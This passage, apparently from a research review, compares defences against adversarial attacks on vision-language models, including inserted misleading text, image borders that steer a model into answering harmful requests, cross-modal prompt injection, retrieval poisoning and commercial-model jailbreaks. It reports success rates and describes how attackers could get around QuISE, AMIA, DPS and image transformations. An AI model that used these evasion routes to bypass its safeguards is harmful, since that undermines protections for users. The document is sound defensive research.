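In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested which changes disable misleading words by altering only the inserted text in 600 attacked pictures. Two vision-language models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly with the inserted words unchanged. Blurring, shrinking or rotating the words, lowering their contrast or changing their font raised this to an average of 64.6%. Deleting them or replacing them with something meaningless or neutral raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures. This helps explain why noisy copies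 did so poorly in Zhou's comparison.

The harm from misleading words in an image depends on the model and the text. *SCAM* (2025) presents 1,162 photographs containing such words and reports tests in which larger language models made vision-language systems less vulnerable. In later tests by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini answered about 99% of the questions on these photographs correctly. When a model wrote misleading text tailored to the picture, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 54.8%. Three smaller open models scored between 4.5% and 17.1% on the same tailored attacks.

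Removing words from a picture is a problem when the user wants the model to read them. Lu and colleagues measured this effect on clean pictures of signs, labels and other text. Their defence, QuISE, finds words in the picture that could influence the answer and replaces them with words unrelated to the picture or the question, such as abstract nouns. It makes two edited pictures this way, each with different replacements. If the model gives the same answer for both, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer for the original picture.

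If a user asks for the price on a label, the model is unlikely to give the same answer for both edited pictures, because their labels show different words. The defence then uses the original picture. If the question is about the fruit behind the label, the model should give the same answer for both edited pictures. The table compares this rule with others on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The second column gives the share of attack-induced errors that the defence corrects, and the third gives the share of the undefended score that remains on clean text-reading questions.

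| Rule | Errors corrected | Clean reading score kept |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, always accepted | 76.5% | 40.5% |
| Two edits that must agree (QuISE) | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| Majority of three edits | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Three edits that must all agree | 72.4% | 83.2% |

Always accepting the answer from one edited picture loses about 60% of the reading score. Requiring two edited pictures to give the same answer recovers most of that loss and corrects almost as many errors. Falling back on the answer for the original picture protects the clean score, and DPS also returns to the full image in its last step. On 9,006 clean questions that didn't require reading, QuISE never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. But an attacker can exploit the fallback, because the defence returns the answer for the attacked picture if the two edited pictures lead to different answers.

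None of the attacks in Zhou's experiments was designed to evade DPS. Zhou and colleagues say that DPS most often fails when the attack survives the crops. An attacker who knew about DPS would aim for that, for example by writing the misleading words across the object or repeating them all over the picture. DPS would then give the model wrong hints from the crops, along with an image that already misleads it. For perturbations, the attacker could average over random crops, as in the attack on Guo's defence.

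### Masking what the question does not need

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) use the question to decide which parts of the picture to hide. Their defence, described in *AMIA*, is for attacks that try to elicit harmful content and needs neither several copies nor a vote:

1. Divide the picture into 16 patches.
2. Convert each patch and the question into embeddings, and black out the three patches least similar to the question.
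3. Ask the model to state the intention behind the request and then answer it safely, in a single response.

Answering with the defence takes about 14% longer than answering without it. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images using three tests. MMVP has questions about visual details, AI2D has questions about school science diagrams, and MMStar covers a range of skills.

| Model | MMVP, without and with | AI2D, without and with | MMStar, without and with |
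|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.3%, 59.3% | 54.6%, 51.3% | 33.2%, 32.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64.3%, 63.0% | 60.2%, 56.9% | 34.5%, 32.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.3%, 71.7% | 80.3%, 78.6% | 60.2%, 57.6% |

The average loss is 1.8 points. It is largest on the diagrams, at 2.8 points, perhaps because a diagram's meaning depends on labels and arrows in many places. A patch can contain the label needed to answer the question even if it has little in common with the question's wording.

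Choosing the patches by relevance preserved more accuracy on clean images. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, masking three random patches lowered MMVP accuracy by 5.0 points, while masking the three least relevant ones lowered it by 1.6. Both methods gave about the same protection against adversarial images paired with harmful requests, raising the share of safe responses from 40.4% to 58.6% with random masking and to 60.1% with relevance-based masking. Masking four patches instead of three noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

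Most of AMIA's protection comes from the instruction to state the intention. This instruction alone raised the share of safe responses to 78.5% and lowered MMVP accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding the relevance-based mask raised the share to 89.5%. The attacks in these tests did not take AMIA into account. The mask leaves 13 of the 16 patches in place, so an attacker who knew the likely question could concentrate the perturbation in the patches most relevant to that question.

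## Cropping, shifting and rescaling against the attacks of 2026

Four studies from 2026 applied crops, compression and other simple transformations to images from new attacks on vision-language models. The transformations stopped some attacks almost completely and barely affected others. Only *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) also measured how the transformations affected performance on clean images.

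### A border that survives rescaling but not a shift

The SteeringFrames attack adds a border to a photograph to steer a model towards behaviour the attacker wants, such as complying with harmful requests. Bissenali and colleagues tested image transformations as defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. They graded its replies to 313 harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies more useful to the person asking. The average score was 0.07 without the attack and 0.57 with it. To measure how much the defences reduced accuracy on clean images, they used 265 ordinary questions about pictures, of which the model answered 70% correctly without a defence.

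| Transformation | Harmful-answer score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 70% |
| Reduced to 75% and enlarged again | 0.48 | – |
| Reduced to 50% and enlarged again | 0.15 | 66% |
| Random crop keeping 98% of each side, enlarged | 0.09 to 0.15 | 68% |
| Reduced to 98% and placed on a grey canvas | 0.09 to 0.15 | 69% |
| Shifted by up to two pixels | 0.09 to 0.15 | – |

The grey canvas imitates a picture inside a screenshot. The last three rows show the mildest setting of each test, and the paper gives a single range of scores for all three. A four-point difference in clean accuracy is only about 11 questions, and the crop's two-point difference is about five, which Bissenali and colleagues do not consider significant.

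### Position and resolution

Rescaling, which reduces an image and enlarges it again, blurs the fine detail but leaves everything in its original place. Shifting moves the pixels without changing their values, except in a thin strip at the edge.

Position matters so much here because each of Qwen2.5-VL's tokens covers a fixed square of 28×28 pixels. The border is one square wide, so it fills only the outermost squares. After a shift of two pixels to the right, each square on the left edge contains 26 columns of border and two of grey filling, and the last two columns of border fall into the next square. About 93% of the border's width is still in its original squares, but the border loses most of its effect.

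*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why vision transformers are so sensitive to position. A transformer divides the image into a fixed grid of squares and turns each square into a token, so even a shift of less than a pixel changes the contents of every square. Comparing the tokens with one another then spreads the change through the whole network. When two crops overlapped heavily, the gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much more consistent than those of the transformers.

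The shift probably lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly because, as Luo and colleagues argued, networks learn to recognise objects at many positions. Removing detail lowers accuracy more, especially on questions about text.

### What the border was prepared for

Bissenali and colleagues used expectation over transformation to prepare the border for JPEG compression, noise and blur, but not for crops, shifts or rescaling. They also tested a version without this preparation, which scored 0.39 with no defence. A slight blur (standard deviation 0.5 pixels) lowered the score to 0.16 without reducing clean accuracy. JPEG compression at quality 100, the mildest setting, had a similar effect.

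The prepared border still scored 0.37 after a blur of one pixel, the strongest blur it had been prepared for. Its score fell to the 0.07 baseline only with a blur of 1.5 pixels, which lowered clean accuracy from 70% to 64%, or with JPEG compression at quality 10, which lowered clean accuracy to 60%.

Preparing the border for blur also made it more resistant to rescaling, which removes detail in a similar way. At 75% of the original size, the prepared border kept most of its effect, while the unprepared one had none. The preparation did not help against shifts, but Bissenali and colleagues call preparing for shifts a natural next step, so a two-pixel shift may not stop later versions of the attack.

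Cutting off the whole border would work however the attacker had prepared it, because none of it would reach the model. On this model's 448×448-pixel input, that means trimming 28 pixels from every side and keeping 77% of the area. The crops in the tests removed at most 45 pixels from the width and 45 from the height, too few to remove the border on all four sides. Trimming every image this way would also cut off the edges of clean photographs, including any text there, and the study did not measure the effect of this.

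### Five defences against one attack

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, compared five defences against an attack called CrossMPI. Its altered images make a model answer a question chosen by the attacker instead of the user's question. The defences were:

- random resizing and padding, with the picture filling between 90% and 100% of the frame's width
- random rotation by up to 15 degrees in either direction
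- JPEG compression at quality 75
- SmoothVLM, here a vote over five copies with 20% of the pixels blacked out
- DPS, which uses the model's answers about three crops as hints.

The attack success rates below are averages over five models, calculated from the paper's results. The attacker computed the perturbations on one of the five, a version of MiniGPT-4. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates for any one model and dataset.

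| Defence | MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | ImageNet | TextVQA (pictures with text) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% | 52–100% |
| DPS | 29.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% | 0–72% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5% | 29.7% | 26.0% | 5–39% |
| Random rotation | 17.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% | 10–35% |
| JPEG compression | 9.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% | 6–25% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 0–10% |

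Resizing and rotation each lower the attacks' average success rate from 86% to 24%, though Yang and colleagues say they give "only limited protection". JPEG compression lowers it to 15% and SmoothVLM to 3%. When the attacker computed the perturbations on either of two other models, the success rates against SmoothVLM were at most 11%.

The percentages mostly differ in steps of about one point, so each result seems to come from roughly 100 images, although the paper reports using 500 images per dataset. The study also did not test SmoothVLM with only one masked copy, so it does not show how much of the protection comes from the vote and how much from the masking.

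DPS was weakest on the model that the attacker had used to compute the perturbations, where 53% to 72% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker used another version of MiniGPT-4, 58% to 83% succeeded on that version but only 2% to 20% on the first. The last step of DPS probably explains this. Unlike SmoothVLM, which takes every answer from an altered copy, DPS gives the model the full image again, with the whole perturbation in its original position. A strong perturbation can then outweigh correct hints from the crops.

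Yang and colleagues did not measure clean accuracy with any of the five defences. A low attack success rate also does not mean that the user got a correct answer, as Sun's tests of SmoothVLM showed.

### The same change with a different result

Random resizing and padding is almost the same as the screenshot test in *SteeringFrames*. Both shrink the picture to no less than 90% of its width and move it to a random position. The border lost most of its effect even when the picture shrank only to 98% of its width, whereas CrossMPI still succeeded 24% of the time under random resizing and padding. Rotating the picture by 15 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 13% of the picture's width, far more than two pixels, and CrossMPI again succeeded 24% of the time.

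This is probably because Yang and colleagues had designed their attack to withstand scaling and rotation, as well as blur, noise and changes in brightness. They had not designed it to withstand JPEG compression, which did more to stop it than resizing or rotation. The comparison with the border is inexact, because the two studies used different models and CrossMPI alters the whole picture, but it suggests that attacks on these models need not be sensitive to position.

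### Poisoned images in a searchable collection

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, tested milder transformations and found much less protection. Their attack adds altered images to the collection that a question-answering system searches, so that it retrieves irrelevant records and answers incorrectly. They selected 100 questions on which the attack had worked, transformed the altered images and repeated the search.

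| Transformation | Poisoned image still retrieved | Attack still successful |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 85 | 98 | 93 |
| Blur of 0.75 pixels | 97 | 95 |
| Edges cropped by 3%, then enlarged | 98 | 96 |
| Reduced to 90% and enlarged again | 79 | 74 |

These images withstood a crop better than rescaling, the opposite of the result for the border. Ju and colleagues suggest that rescaling did more damage because it recalculates the pixel values by interpolation. But the crop also involves interpolation, and the blur probably removes at least as much fine detail as a reduction to 90%, so the reason is still unclear.

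The attack is probably hard to disrupt because it needs so little to succeed. Each question had three poisoned images, and the attack succeeded if at least one stayed among the top three search results and the model then gave a wrong answer. An image can therefore lose part of its advantage in the search and the attack can still succeed. CrossMPI, by contrast, has to make the model give a particular answer.

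Ju and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for these transformations. In a searchable collection, part of any loss of accuracy would come from ordinary pictures becoming harder to find. They did report clean accuracy for a defence that works like a vote over different wordings of the question. The system searched with the original question and three rewordings, then merged the four rankings. Average attack success fell from 77.6% to 60.1%, so most attacks still worked. There was no apparent loss of accuracy without poisoned images, which was 31.2%, compared with 30.4% for a single search.

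### Blur and compression on commercial models

In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested JPEG compression and blur as defences on three commercial models. Their attack combines an altered image with an altered request to obtain harmful answers. Without a defence, it succeeded 69.7% of the time on GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), 70.7% on Gemini 3.0 Flash and 67.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both transformations lowered the success rate on all three models, blur more than compression, but Lan and colleagues describe the remaining rates as "relatively high".

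Changing the image can stop only part of this attack, because the altered request also contributes. When Lan and colleagues left out the image perturbation, the attack still succeeded 40% to 45% of the time. Even a transformation that removed the perturbation completely would therefore lower the success rate by only about 25 to 28 percentage points.

They had prepared the attack for crops but did not test cropping as a defence. They also did not measure clean accuracy after blur or compression.

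### Preparation and strength

All four studies tested JPEG compression, and three of them give figures for it.

| Attack | Prepared for JPEG | JPEG quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteeringFrames, unprepared border | No | 100 | Score falls from 0.39 to about 0.16 |
| SteeringFrames, prepared border | Yes | 10 | Score falls from 0.57 to the 0.07 baseline |
| CrossMPI | No | 75 | Success falls from 86% to 15% |
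| FAIRP | No | 85 | 93 of 100 attacks still work |

The two SteeringFrames rows are the clearest evidence that preparation matters, because the model and the attacker's aim are the same in both. Almost lossless compression weakened the unprepared border, but weakening the prepared one took compression that lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

But preparation does not explain why FAIRP did so much better than CrossMPI, since neither attack had been prepared for JPEG. The strength of the compression may explain part of the difference, because quality 85 is milder than 75. It can't be the whole reason, because even quality 100 was enough against the unprepared border. FAIRP also has an easier aim and no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, whereas the border's changes stay within 32/255 and CrossMPI's average limit is 16/255.

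A defender can counter a prepared attack with a stronger transformation than the attacker allowed for, as with the 1.5-pixel blur. Whether this is practical depends on how much the transformation lowers performance on clean images. SmoothVLM had the lowest average attack success rate in the CrossMPI tests, but its effect on clean images in those tests is unknown. The nearest measurement is the 14-point loss on MM-Vet, which came from a vote over noisy copies instead of masked ones.
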